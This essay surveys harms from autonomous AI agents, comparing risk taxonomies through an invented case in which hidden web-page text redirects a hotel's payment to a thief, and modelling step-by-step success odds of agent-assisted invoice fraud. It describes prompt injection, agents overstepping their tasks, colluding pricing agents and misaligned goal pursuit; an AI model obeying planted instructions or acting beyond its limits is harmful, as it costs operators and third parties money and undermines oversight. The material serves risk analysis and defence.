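# Autonomous AI agents: the harms they could cause, the capabilities behind them, and how to prepare in advance

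## What an AI agent is, and what harm from one requires

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human supervision. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) distinguishes agents, which work through a task on the user's behalf, from chatbots that respond to questions and instructions. People now use agents to write software, do research and deal with customers. Agents are useful for this work because they keep going and act on real accounts and files, but this also lets them do damage. Preparing for that damage means sorting the possible harms, identifying and measuring the capabilities each harm requires, and deciding what to do while proof is still missing. All of this depends on understanding how an agent gets from an instruction to an effect in the world.

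### A model in a loop

An AI agent is a model together with the tools it can use and the code that connects them to it. The model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. It cannot open a mailbox or move money on its own, so developers give it tools such as a web browser or a computer interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "scaffolding" for these tools and the connecting code.

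An office manager might give an agent the job of paying the month's supplier invoices. The manager is the operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent its task and gives it access. The scaffolding gives the model the instruction, a list of the tools it may call and any notes from earlier work. The model produces a request to list the unread messages in the inbox. The scaffolding runs the request and gives the result to the model, which produces the next request, perhaps to compare an invoice with its order. The cycle repeats until the model reports that the job is finished, or until a person or a preset limit on steps or spending stops it.

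This cycle is older than today's language models. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes it from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (training software by reward). The agent selects actions, the environment responds and presents new situations, and the exchange goes on continually. The textbook defines the environment as everything outside the agent. This broad definition is useful because the same agent can be harmless in one environment and dangerous in another.

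The model can use information from earlier steps only if the scaffolding shows it again, so an agent on a long job keeps notes, called its memory, on details such as which invoices it has already paid. An agent's permissions are the actions that its operator authorises, such as payments of up to £500. Some agents also hand work to other agents. In a multi-agent system for a literature review, a lead agent might split the question into parts and give each part to a subagent. This saves time, but one agent's error can spread to the others, and agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way.

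The model receives the operator's instruction as text, along with everything the agent reads while working. An outsider can exploit this through prompt injection, which is planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction, invisible to the manager, to pay a different account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such attacks as particularly hard to defend against, because they arrive in content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

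### What changes when software acts as well as answers

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination. They give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes up the result. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest, so the user no longer decides which papers are relevant.

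Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. The office manager said "pay the invoices" but didn't say what to do about a duplicate, or about a supplier whose bank details changed last week. Much of the value of agents comes from this freedom. Chan and colleagues point out that a system with more choice of methods searches a larger space of solutions and may find one that no human would have found. That space also includes methods the operator would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

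A second characteristic, directness of impact, is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world with no human in between. A user can delete a foolish email that a chatbot has drafted, but not one that an agent has already sent. Having a human review each action before it takes effect lowers the directness, but it also uses up much of the time that the agent was supposed to save. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, failures by agents can do more harm than failures by other systems mainly because people have fewer chances to step in.

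Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts *as if* somebody had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. The definition covers only behaviour, so it applies whether or not the system is conscious or has desires. Talk of an agent's "goals" is best read the same way throughout the subject. Suppose the manager tells the agent to reduce the number of open invoices. The agent could do this by paying them or by archiving them unpaid, and a strongly goal-directed system with a crude objective has no reason to prefer paying them.

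Long-term planning involves decisions that depend on one another over time or on predictions about the distant future. If the agent matches an invoice to the wrong supplier early on, thirty later steps may build on that mistake, each sensible given the one before. A supervisor who checks steps one at a time can miss a problem with the whole sequence.

Agency in this sense differs from autonomy, by which engineers usually mean the ability to run for a long time without a human operator. A factory robot may be highly autonomous, but Chan and colleagues do not count it as having agency because it stays inside the factory and affects only the product it is making. Lack of supervision alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a system could cause. An agent that holds a company's bank credentials may deserve more worry than an unsupervised factory robot, even if the agent checks in with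 its operator every ten minutes.

Some critics object to calling software an "agent" because, in their view, the word hides the people who built it and excuses them from responsibility. Chan and colleagues share the concern but use the word to counter the assumption that developers fully control what their systems do. They hold that people are still responsible, and they compare this to employment law, where an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Their reply seems right but limited. The four characteristics can't be added up to show that one agent has twice the agency of another, so they work better as a list of questions to ask about a proposed use.

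### Hazard, harm and risk

An agent with a great deal of agency may never hurt anybody, so it helps to distinguish between hazard, harm and risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "hazard" for an event or activity that could cause harm, and "risk" for the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A wet floor in a shop, for example, is a hazard, and a broken wrist is a harm. The risk depends on how likely a customer is to slip and how bad the fall would be. A dead light bulb over the floor would be a risk factor, which is something that raises the probability or severity of harm.

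Multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity can give a misleading picture of an agent's risk. Suppose the invoice agent makes 500 payments a month, sends one in a thousand to the wrong account, and loses £2,000 each time. The expected loss is 500 × 1/1,000 × £2,000, or £1,000 a month. Suppose a second agent never misdirects an ordinary payment but has a one in a thousand chance each month of emptying an account that holds £1 million. Its expected loss is also £1,000 a month. The office could tolerate the first agent's losses for years, but it might not survive the loss of £1 million in a single month. Anyone preparing for harm has to consider probability and severity separately, because their product doesn't distinguish between these two agents.

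### The three conditions

Three conditions must come together before an AI agent does something serious, according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, listed them as "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it." The release announced the panel's brief on the breach of Hugging Face, an online AI platform, by agents that OpenAI was testing. Bengio credited the conditions to researchers' long-standing warnings, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had set out nearly the same list in February.

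Both lists concern loss of control rather than harm in general, but the two bodies define it differently. The panel uses the term for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A brief, local episode can therefore count as loss of control under the panel's definition but not under the report's. The panel's definition is more useful for preparation because it also covers cases that people can still recover from.

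The three conditions correspond to three terms that evaluators of AI systems use, and to the motive, means and opportunity that detectives look for. Speeding illustrates each one.

| Condition named by the panel | Factor in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General term | Detective's word | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned goal | Harmful propensity | Propensity: how often an agent does a given thing when nobody has told it to | Motive | How often a driver speeds unprompted |
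| The capability to pursue it | Sufficient capabilities | Capability: what an agent can do when it tries, given suitable tools | Means | Being able to handle a car at 200 km/h |
| An environment that allows it | Enabling deployment environment | Affordance: what an agent's surroundings let it do | Opportunity | The keys, a fast car and an empty motorway |

The match is good but not perfect, because a goal explains behaviour, while a propensity is only how often the behaviour tends to occur. An evaluator can establish that an agent oversteps in two runs out of a hundred without knowing why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* connects the two by defining misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. It describes two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, the goal people give the system is a poor stand-in for the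 one they meant, as with the count of open invoices. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. If the correct file was always the newest one in the training examples, an agent may have learned to pick the newest file.

An agent can also do harm repeatedly without a conflicting goal, simply by being bad at its job. The panel's brief distinguishes this from pursuing a goal the user never wanted, in a passage that Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length. A system that gives wrong answers from ignorance or by chance often improves when its developers make it more competent. A system that consistently pursues an unwanted goal may get worse, because better planning helps it achieve that goal. An observer who sees only the damage may not know which kind of failure caused it, and therefore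 whether making the model more capable would be helpful or dangerous.

Tools cause confusion too, because a court would probably count the burglar's crowbar as part of the means, while AI evaluators would call it an affordance. Knowing how to use the crowbar is the capability. Affordances also include permissions, credentials, network access and money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the deployment environment into access (the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world), permissions, and criticality (the importance of whatever the system touches). Access and permissions are affordances. Criticality describes the stakes. An agent with permission to restart a computer could do much more harm in the control room of a power grid than in a school library.

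If all three conditions are necessary for harm, removing any one of them should be enough to prevent it. The environment looks like the easiest to change, because an operator can withdraw a permission in an afternoon, while alignment in general remains, in the report's phrase, "an open scientific problem". But the conditions are not independent. The report refers to contexts where systems "have or can gain" the access to cause harm, and permissions that restrict a weak agent may not restrict a stronger one that can find a way around them.

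The conditions also describe only one way humans could lose control of AI. The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, calls capable agents with conflicting goals "one possible route" to that outcome.

### When a person supplies the goal

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an agent to cause, for example by having it write and send a thousand messages impersonating a bank. The agent may be doing exactly what its operator asked. Training agents to follow their operators more faithfully would help against misalignment but not against misuse, and it may even make agents more useful to people who intend harm.

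The other two conditions change as well. A human partner can fill the gaps in an agent's abilities. If the agent cannot get past an identity check, for example, the fraudster can do it. People who misuse agents can also supply affordances, such as money, accounts and computers. An agent may therefore need less capability to contribute to a given harm under human direction than to cause it alone. This is one reason the schemes for classifying harms generally put misuse in its own category.

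Prompt injection falls between these cases. A person supplies the harmful goal, but that person is an outsider, and the operator is often the victim. Loss of control can also be something a person intends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers the possibility that someone might deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice, a belief that people should have less control over AI, or emotional attachment to the system. The report says it is highly uncertain how common these motives are and whether people who hold them could direct future systems.

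## How to sort the harms

Hard cases such as prompt injection are a good test of a classification. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites a count of at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that draws on them, lists over 1,700 risks.

The three authors, writing for Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, doubt that any one taxonomy could serve everybody. Researchers want a full catalogue, engineers want risks arranged by stage of development, policymakers want principles, and auditors want risks they can test one at a time.

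An invented case can help compare them. A hotel asks an AI agent to order 40 desk chairs. The agent opens the web page of a supplier that the hotel has used before. A thief has hacked the page and added text, invisible to human visitors, that gives a different bank account for payments. The agent pays £6,000 into that account instead of the supplier's, reports that it has placed the order, and moves on to the next item.

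### By broad cause

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control as well as ordinary unreliability, such as made-up information and faulty code. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The division is meant to show policymakers roughly which parts of government should be concerned with which risks.

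The theft of the hotel's £6,000 fits under two of the three headings. It looks like malicious use because a thief intended it, but it looks just as much like a malfunction because the hotel's agent failed at an ordinary job. The choice of heading can affect which safeguards a developer uses. A developer worried about malicious use will train its models to refuse harmful requests and look for criminals among its customers. Neither measure would have stopped this theft, because the thief was never a customer and the hotel's request was innocent.

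The heading "malfunction" covers both agents that are merely incompetent and agents that competently pursue something nobody asked for. Anyone preparing for harm should keep the two apart, as the UN panel's brief does.

Agents appear under all of these headings but don't have their own. Under cyberattacks, for example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That skill is as useful for fixing software as for attacking it. Whether it is used maliciously depends on who runs the agent, which a developer testing a model before release can't know.

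### By the operator's intent

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) starts with the person behind the agent, because its aim is to trace harmful agents to the accounts that run them. The victim can see what an agent did, and the company that hosts the model has logs with account names, but neither can easily match its records to the other's. The paper proposes putting distinctive content where the agent will read it, then asking the company to search its logs for that content. A well-meaning operator won't try to strip the content out, but a criminal may, so how robust the tracing has to be depends on the operator's intent.

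Chocron and colleagues classify harm from a benign operator's agent as unintentional and sort it by source. In an agent-side failure, the agent misreads its goal or takes it too far. In their example, a customer-retention agent discovers that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and escalates into harassment. An operator-side failure comes from a bad set-up, as when a price-monitoring agent sends another company's service millions of queries an hour. In an environment-side failure, outside content redirects the agent. They classify harm from a malicious operator's agent as intentional and sort it by target: computer systems, individuals, collectives (for example, through disinformation or market manipulation), shared resources, and other AI systems.

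The chair theft is an unintentional, environment-side failure. Chocron and colleagues discuss a very similar case, in which text on a web page causes a browsing agent to send data to an attacker. They treat the operator's account as responsible for the session and the outside attacker as the proximate cause. This distinction helps show what tracing can achieve. Tracing the purchasing agent leads to the hotel, which can then switch the agent off, but the thief has to be found separately.

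Because one branch is sorted by source and the other by target, similar harms can end up in different branches. Harassment by the customer-retention agent goes under agent-side failures, while harassment by an agent that somebody uses to harass a former partner goes under attacks on individuals, even though the messages might be equally frightening. Anyone who wants to know how much harassment agents cause has to search both branches and add up the results.

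Intent is also hard to judge from outside. A company whose service is failing under millions of queries may not know for days whether they come from a careless operator or an attacker. It has to limit the traffic either way, so knowing the operator's intent is more useful for the investigation than for the first response.

### Along separate dimensions

A list such as "prompt injection, unauthorised access, financial loss" mixes a method of attack, something the agent did, and a result, so all three could describe the same event. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG* (2026) criticises earlier lists of agent risks for this and replaces the single list with three questions: where the risk came from, how the agent went wrong, and what harm followed.

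Each question has a fixed set of answers. There are eight sources, in four groups: user input, what the agent observes, outside tools, and the agent's own reasoning. There are eleven failure modes and ten kinds of real-world harm, including financial loss, psychological harm and unfair allocation of resources. That makes 8 × 11 × 10 = 880 combinations, though many would never occur. The laboratory uses the scheme to train small models that read the whole record of an agent's steps and diagnose what went wrong. In the hotel example, reading the whole record would matter because the agent's last message, that it had placed the order, looks normal.

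Two of the three questions are easy to answer for the theft. The source is what the scheme calls indirect prompt injection, and the harm is financial. Careful people could disagree about the failure mode, because the agent spent money without asking for confirmation, which is one mode, and gave a legitimate payment tool the wrong account number, which is another.

Separate dimensions reduce the overlap between labels but don't remove it, even in *AgentDoG*, which proposed the scheme. One passage treats unauthorised access as a real-world harm, and another treats it as a kind of behaviour. The paper also lists unauthorised disclosure of information as a failure mode and describes a privacy harm in nearly the same words.

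*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only two dimensions. Five "risk entries" describe how the danger arises: through the user, untrusted outside content, a compromised tool, the agent's stored memory, or the agent's own bad judgement with no attacker involved. Seven "impacts" describe the result. Together they form a grid of 35 cells for planning security tests. Each of the 496 basic test tasks is assigned one entry and one impact, which shows which combinations the tests cover.

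The chair theft goes in the cell that combines untrusted outside content with financial and transactional risks. Li and colleagues list replacing the recipient of a payment as an example of that impact. Of their 181 tasks with instructions planted in outside content, 39 involve financial services. A hotel choosing between two purchasing agents could run these tasks on both.

Two items, compromised tools and contaminated memory, appear both as entries and as impacts. Suppose the hidden text makes the hotel's agent save the thief's account number, and a month later the agent uses that number again. The first event is classified as outside content leading to contaminated memory, and the second as contaminated memory leading to a financial loss. Li and colleagues defend the repetition on the grounds that contamination as an impact is what the attacker achieved, while contamination as an entry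 is the condition in which a test begins. This is a good defence for designing tests, but someone counting incidents could count this single break-in twice because it fills two cells.

The seven impacts don't include a category for physical or psychological harm. Some of them are steps toward harm. For example, an agent that has acquired extra privileges hasn't hurt anybody until it uses them. *AgentDoG* covers a wider range of harms, but both schemes are for examining one agent at a time.

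### By security threat

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is known for short lists of the security risks that software builders should deal with first. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) had more than 100 contributing experts and practitioners, and is meant as a starting point for people who build and defend agents. The table applies each of its ten entries to the hotel.

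| Entry | Plain meaning | Does it apply to the chair theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's objective or decisions | Yes |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Yes, it used the payment tool to pay a thief |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts beyond its proper access | Only if its bank login allowed more than the job needed |
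| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone has tampered with a component the agent relies on | No, the thief altered a web page and left the agent's components alone |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that it shouldn't | No |
| Memory and context poisoning | False material in memory changes later behaviour | Only if the agent saved the account number |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Fake messages between agents misdirect them | No |
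| Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | Only if other agents picked up the number |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful | Only if a manager approved the payment on the agent's word |
| Rogue agents | The agent is misaligned, conceals things or directs itself | No |

The theft matches two entries and could match four more, depending on the details. This overlap would be a serious fault in a system for counting incidents, but it matters little in a checklist, where each match is one more thing for the builder to fix. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* lists ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs as causes of tool misuse, and a builder can work on each separately.

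None of the ten entries covers an operator who sets out to do harm, so a fraudster whose agent is well defended against outsiders would do well on the checklist. The list also leaves out what happens to a society that comes to rely on agents.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the list responds to real incidents and that "these are not theoretical risks". In their post, they name an example for six of the ten entries. The four without one include insecure inter-agent communication and cascading failures, the two entries that most clearly involve several systems.

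### When the harm takes more than one agent

Research on agent security may have a similar gap. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had carried out attacks and published materials such as code or data. Most of the evidence concerned single agents that researchers attacked through prompts, memory or tools. Complex multi-agent systems and threats that develop over a long time received less coverage. Baek and colleagues warn that this pattern describes the studies they selected and doesn't prove that the wider field has the same gap.

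*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) provides the categories that the single-agent schemes lack. It sorts failures between agents by the agents' incentives.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. The hotel's purchasing agent and its maintenance agent might each notice that the hotel is short of chairs and order 40. In conflict, the agents' goals differ. Two hotels' agents might compete for a supplier's last 40 chairs, each making and cancelling reservations to keep the other out, until the supplier can't sell to anybody. Collusion is cooperation that the rest of us don't want. The pricing agents of several suppliers might settle on a high price without instructions from anyone, and every hotel would pay more.

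Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A reliable way for agents to share their plans could prevent the hotel's duplicate order, but the suppliers' agents could also use it to keep prices high. Testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal either problem, because each might do its own job well, and the colluding suppliers may be happy with their agents.

The chair theft involves only one agent, so the labels miscoordination, conflict and collusion don't apply. Suppose the purchasing agent passes the false account number to the agents of 30 other hotels in the same group, and each of them orders £6,000 of chairs. The total loss becomes 31 × £6,000, or £186,000. The three labels still fit poorly, because the agents had the same goal and cooperated in spreading the false number. That spread fits better in Hammond and colleagues' separate list of seven risk factors, which includes network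 effects and multi-agent security.

### When there is no single event

Some harms build up without any event that a person could report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers these under systemic risks, in one section on labour markets and another on human autonomy. The EU AI Act uses "systemic" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so one catastrophic cyberattack could be a systemic risk under the Act but malicious use in the report.

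Dependence belongs under human autonomy. The report cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. Suppose the hotel's manager checks every payment in January, one in ten by June and none by December. Nothing has gone wrong, and the agent may have saved the hotel a lot of money, but nobody is likely to notice if a familiar supplier has a new bank account. The staff's loss of skill is a harm in itself, and it makes a sudden harm like the theft more likely.

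The report has no separate section on concentration of power. Agents could contribute to it if a single company supplied the purchasing agents for most of a country's hotels. That company could influence which furniture makers stay in business, even if every agent worked properly and nobody broke a law. People will disagree about whether this is already a harm or becomes one only when the company abuses its position. An argument for counting it early is that the hotels may have no other provider to switch to by the time the abuse occurs.

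Labour-market effects are just as hard to trace to a single event. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence from before December 2025, found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. No particular agent caused any such decline, and no operator could prevent it by changing a setting.

Auditors haven't worked out how to test for slow harms. Galdon Clavell and colleagues have a category for over-reliance, loss of skills and loss of meaningful human control, but they class it as "emerging" and haven't published it in full because it needs more validation in practice. An incident log won't help much with these harms, and the hotel would do better to track how many payments a person still checks and how long the staff would take to do the buying themselves.

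### What changes with the label

The same £6,000 leads to different first steps under different schemes.

| Scheme | Label for the theft | Sensible first step |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use or malfunction | Decide whether crime policy or product reliability needs attention |
| Chocron and colleagues | Unintentional harm, environment-side | Trace the agent, warn the hotel, and look for the thief separately |
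| *AgentDoG* | Indirect prompt injection, unconfirmed action, financial harm | Find the step that went wrong and add a check there |
| Li and colleagues | Outside content leading to a financial impact | Test the agent on similar tasks before using it again |
| OWASP | Goal hijack and tool misuse | Restrict the agent's inputs and its use of the payment tool |
| Hammond and colleagues | None, unless the theft spreads | Check whether other agents have the false account number |

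Most of these steps are compatible, so a sensible hotel would take several of them. The disagreement over intent is more serious. The theft can count as malicious in the first row but is unintentional in the second, because the first label describes the thief's intent and the second describes the hotel's. Two databases of the same hundred thefts could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about how much harm from agents is deliberate. Readers can't interpret a figure for deliberate harm without knowing whose intent it refers to.

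When the problem is over also depends on the scheme. If the bank refunds the £6,000, the financial harm is largely gone, but the weakness that OWASP would call goal hijack remains, and another thief can use it.

The most useful distinction for preparing in advance is between an attacker's way in and the resulting harm, because each needs its own defence. The hotel could try to stop its agent from obeying text on web pages, which is difficult. It could also cap payments to new accounts at £500, which would limit the loss even if the thief found an unforeseen way in.

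### Common mistakes

Galdon Clavell and colleagues think most taxonomies confuse mechanisms, harms and root causes. They give the example of bias, where catalogues list "dataset bias" (a mechanism), "discriminatory outcomes" (a harm) and "lack of team diversity" (a root cause) side by side. Doctors avoid the same confusion by separating diseases from symptoms and treatments. An auditor working from a mixed list can't tell which items to measure, which to look for as signs, and which to recommend changing. In the hotel case, the lost £6,000 is the harm to measure, the hidden text is the mechanism, and the agent's unlimited access to the bank account is a root cause to change.

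Double counting often follows. If the hotel group's risk register lists the £6,000 theft under both goal hijack and tool misuse, the theft will add £12,000 to the total losses. Several labels can still be useful on one event. Baek and colleagues deliberately allow them because an attack may enter a system at one point and do its damage at another. It is safer to record each event once, with as many labels as it needs.

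People also forget third parties. The hotel's register will show a loss to the hotel, but if the hotel refuses to pay twice, the supplier has lost 40 chairs and may not know that an agent was involved. A security checklist encourages this oversight because the person filling it in is usually protecting their own system. Chocron and colleagues do better by starting with a victim who has no connection with the operator. In their price-monitoring example, the agent does no obvious damage to its operator, and all the harm falls on the company receiving the queries and its other customers.

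### How little the existing frameworks cover agents

An established framework may miss risks specific to agents, even if it is followed carefully. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their own taxonomy with 18 outside frameworks, including laws, technical standards and academic catalogues. At least ten had close matches for privacy, but their table shows only five with close matches for risks specific to agents. Those five are three frameworks made for agents, including OWASP's list, along with IBM's AI Risk Atlas and AIR 2024, a taxonomy drawn from regulations and company policies. The accompanying discussion omits AIR 2024 and counts only four. The EU AI Act and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework have weaker matches, and the other eleven have none.

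Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute this to timing. Laws and standards take years to negotiate, while agents came into use in roughly eighteen months, so the binding frameworks were finished before or just as agents became common. They conclude that an audit of an agent against the EU AI Act or the main international standard for managing AI will be partial, and that auditors should also use one of the frameworks made for agents.

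The exact numbers may be unreliable. Eticas made the comparison itself, by hand, and calls the matches tentative. It is also an audit firm promoting its own taxonomy, so it benefits if other frameworks look incomplete. And a framework can apply to agents without mentioning them. For example, stealing £6,000 from a hotel is a crime whatever software made the payment. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the terms frameworks use than about legal protection. The terms still matter, because an auditor working from a checklist is unlikely to test for something that isn't on it.

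### A working list

Six categories are enough for most preparation. They depend on how the harm begins, and leave the result to a separate note.

| Category | How the harm begins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The operator intends it | A fraudster has an agent send fake invoices to hotels |
| Hijacking | An outsider redirects somebody else's agent | Hidden text sends the chair money to a thief |
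| Error | The agent does its task badly, or the operator set it up badly | The agent orders 400 chairs instead of 40 |
| Overstepping | The agent does something outside its task or limits that nobody told it to do | The agent opens a credit account to get a discount |
| Interaction | Several agents produce a harm that no one agent's conduct explains | Suppliers' pricing agents keep prices high |
| Slow harm | It accumulates with no single event | Nobody at the hotel can do the buying any more |

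Overstepping includes control incidents and, at the extreme, loss of control through an agent's own actions. If a person deliberately sets an agent to escape human control, that is misuse. Error and overstepping will sometimes be hard to tell apart, because an agent may misunderstand its limits and so exceed them. If the record doesn't show which happened, it is better to write down both possibilities than to guess.

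Each event gets one category and a note of what the harm was and who suffered it. The ten kinds of harm in *AgentDoG* can be used to describe what the harm was. The chair theft is then recorded once, as hijacking, with a financial loss of £6,000 to the hotel or the supplier, whichever bears the loss.

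## How to trace a harm back to the capabilities it needs

Categories group harms by how they begin. Preparing for a harm also requires working out its path, the ordered steps that must all succeed before anyone loses money or gets hurt. Each step needs a capability, and often one step is so hard that it prevents the others from leading to harm. A simple case of misuse, in which a fraudster's agent sends fake invoices to hotels, illustrates the whole method.

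### Writing down the steps

In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear and aerospace engineers trace the sequences of events that could end in, say, a damaged reactor core, and estimate how likely each sequence is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces paths in both directions. An assessor works forward from something the system can do to what could follow, and backward from a harm to what must have happened just before it. Forward tracing can reveal harms that nobody has suffered yet, while backward tracing keeps the assessment focused on losses that people would notice.

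Suppose a fraudster has used a fake invoice to take £6,000 from a hotel. Working backward, the fraudster must have moved the money out of the receiving account before the bank froze it. Before that, the hotel must have approved the payment, and so on back to the choice of hotel. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) includes a step only if failing at it would clearly ruin the attack. Good spelling would help a fake invoice, but it doesn't count as a step because hotels sometimes pay badly spelled ones.

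The success rates in this table are invented.

| Step | Capability it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a hotel and learn who supplies it | Research | 0.9 |
| 2. Get an employee to reply | Persuasion | 0.5 |
| 3. Keep up the impersonation through follow-up questions | Deception | 0.8 |
| 4. Get the payment approved despite the hotel's checks | Persuasion and deception | 0.3 |
| 5. Move the money before the bank freezes it | Handling accounts and payments | 0.6 |

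### Naming the capabilities

The names in the middle column could come from several lists. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (which includes being able to tell a test from real use) and self-proliferation. The list leaves out generally useful abilities such as browsing the web, which the hotel fraud needs. The paper focuses on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so its list is a poor fit for a £6,000 theft.

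In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) offer a more everyday list of capabilities for organisations that deploy agents: cognitive ones such as planning, interaction ones such as making business transactions, and operational ones such as running code. They analyse capabilities rather than tools because many products let an agent search the web, a single product may allow dozens of different actions, and a rule written for one search tool soon goes out of date.

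Their definition counts any action a system can carry out with its tools and resources as a capability, so it mixes capability with affordance. Keeping the two separate is better for tracing a harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) does this for one step of a cyberattack by multiplying the chance of having access by the chance of success given access. In the hotel case, the fraudster might have a usable bank account 75% of the time, and the agent might move the money in time in 80% of those cases. The chance of success at step 5 would then be 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Banks can reduce the first probability, and the model's developer may be able to reduce the second.

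### Multiplying the steps

If all five steps must succeed, the chance that one attempt works is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.0648, or about 6.5%.

A fraudster with an agent will try more than once. The chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is (1 − 0.0648)²⁰, or about 26%, so the chance of at least one success is about 74%.

Suppose a better model raises the weakest step's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.9. The chance per attempt triples to about 19%, and the chance over 20 attempts rises to about 99%. Making step 1 certain would raise the chance per attempt only from 6.5% to 7.2%. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a similar exercise called bottleneck analysis, in which the assessor raises one capability, or one feature of the surroundings, to its highest plausible level, holds everything else fixed, and asks what becomes possible.

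The step with the lowest success rate isn't always the one to watch for improvement. If the hotels' checks hold step 4 at 0.3 whatever the agent does, the most room for improvement is in step 2, where raising the rate from 0.5 to 0.9 would bring the total to about 12%. For defenders, halving the success rate of any step halves the total, so they can pick whichever step is easiest to disrupt, even if it is one the agent usually succeeds at.

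The chance that an attempt succeeds is only one of four factors that Murray and colleagues multiply to estimate risk. The others are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, and the damage from each success. If ten fraudsters each made 100 attempts a year, with a 6.48% chance of success and £6,000 stolen per success, they would steal £388,800 a year on average. An agent no more convincing than a human fraudster could still double that figure by making twice as many attempts.

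### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the success rates of the steps works only if each rate is the chance of success *given that the earlier steps succeeded*. Suppose half of all hotels are careless, and an agent gets past two checks at those hotels but neither check at the others. It passes each check half the time, so multiplying the two rates gives 25%. Its actual chance of passing both is 50%, because whenever it gets past the first check it also gets past the second. Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts to estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded.

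Repeated attempts, like steps, are not necessarily independent. Suppose half the hotels phone the supplier about any new bank account, which always stops the agent. At the other hotels, the agent gets through step 4 60% of the time, so the average is still 30%. If the agent tries 20 hotels picked at random, the chance of at least one theft is still 74%. If it tries the same hotel 20 times, the chance drops to about 47%, because half the time it has picked a hotel where it can never succeed. A real hotel would also grow suspicious after repeated attempts. But an agent that learns from its failures could do better at the twentieth hotel than at the first.

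Errors matter less when an agent can recover from them. If it gets up to three independent tries at each step, and nobody notices the failures, its chance of completing step 4 rises from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. With similar gains at the other steps, its chance of completing the whole path rises from 6.5% to about 53%. Three attempts at the whole path, with only one try per step, would give it about an 18% chance. An evaluator who allows one try per step could therefore badly underestimate a persistent agent.

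A human partner can do a step for the agent. If the fraudster telephones the hotel and gets the payment approved, the agent has only four steps left and about a 22% chance of completing them all. Shevlane and colleagues point out that hired workers or other AI systems can also do steps that the agent cannot. A finding that an agent cannot do step 4 is therefore reassuring only if nobody is likely to do it for the agent.

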